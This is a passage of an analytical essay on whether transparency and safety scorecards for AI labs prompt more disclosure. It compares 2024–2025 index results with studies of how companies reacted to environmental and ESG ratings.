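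One of the 2025 disclosures, on how companies guard against theft, directly concerns safety. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft. Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to their own index. The two groups of companies are different, so the figures don't show exactly how many companies changed.

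The fall in the average from 58 to 40.69 is hard to interpret. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. A company could therefore disclose exactly as much as before and get a lower score. The group of companies had also changed. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, but it is unclear how much of each loss came from disclosing less.

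Some of the decline reflected real changes in practice. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025. Participation also fell from 14 companies to 7. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting reports, while Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and others declined to take part. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

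Similar methods could produce similar results for the AI Safety Index. Asking a lab for a particular fact seems to work better than giving it a poor grade and waiting, and the institute's survey already asks for such facts on a small scale. Showing labs their draft results might also work, since a lab about to lose a point has an immediate reason to publish something. The institute's description of its method includes a survey before grading, but no stage at which labs respond to draft grades.

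A company can usually raise its score more easily on the transparency index than on the AI Safety Index. It can earn a transparency point by naming the firm that supplies its computing power, whereas an AI Safety Index reviewer has to be persuaded that a lab's tests are any good. Companies also disclosed much less about their models' risks than about their abilities. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies avoid publishing risks because it could expose them to lawsuits, a fear that an email from a researcher won't remove.

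Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If that is also true of the AI Safety Index, a mid-ranked lab would have little reason to publish more until another lab overtook it.

### What happened after poor environmental ratings

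To measure the effect of a grade, one would compare companies that received a poor grade with similar companies that received none. Research on environmental ratings comes much closer to this than any research on AI labs. In *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred US companies. An independent agency had rated environmental records to help investors choose socially responsible companies.

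The agency then expanded its coverage and rated many companies for the first time. The companies had not asked for ratings, and the agency was not reacting to a recent change in their behavior. Chatterji and Toffel could therefore compare how companies behaved before and after the expansion. They found that companies with poor ratings improved more than the rest. They expected the effect to be strongest where improvement was cheap or where a company had more to gain from it.

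That pattern fits some of what happened at AI labs. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, which took little effort because the policy already existed. Pledges to pause are harder to keep, and labs weakened them.

Five labs received a D or a D- in the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index. If poor grades spurred improvement, most of them should have done better in the following summer edition, but only Meta did. Alibaba Cloud kept its D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell. Six months may be too short for a lab to respond, and changes to the panel and the indicators also affected the scores. Five labs are too few for a firm conclusion either way.

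There are two other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. First, investors used the environmental ratings, so a poor one could make it harder for a company to attract money, but there is little sign that investors use the AI scorecards. Second, Chatterji and Toffel could check companies' pollution separately from their ratings. The AI scorecards mostly grade documents, so a lab that writes better documents gets a better grade whether or not its models are safer.

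A good rating can also have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study in which companies that the same agency had rated as generous later cut their charitable giving by about 25%. The researchers suspected that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money and didn't want the extra scrutiny. Anthropic, which has come first in every edition of the Index, could in theory react the same way, but a C+ is probably too little praise to worry its investors.

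Adding more labs to the scorecards would not fully solve the problem of comparing graded labs with ungraded ones. Sharkey and Bromley, in a 2015 article on the same agency's environmental ratings, argued that ratings can also influence a company indirectly, through the ratings of its peers. Microsoft, for example, isn't in the AI Safety Index, but its managers can read what reviewers criticized at Google and OpenAI. If Microsoft then published more, comparing it with the graded labs would understate the Index's effect.

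A more practical test of the scorecards' influence is whether labs meet requests that no law covers. If Mistral publishes a safety framework next year, the cause could as easily be European enforcement as the F it received in July 2026. But none of the four legal instruments gives outside testers the freedom to publish their findings. The Index and SaferAI both ask for this freedom, and as of mid-2026 no leading lab had granted it for pre-release tests.
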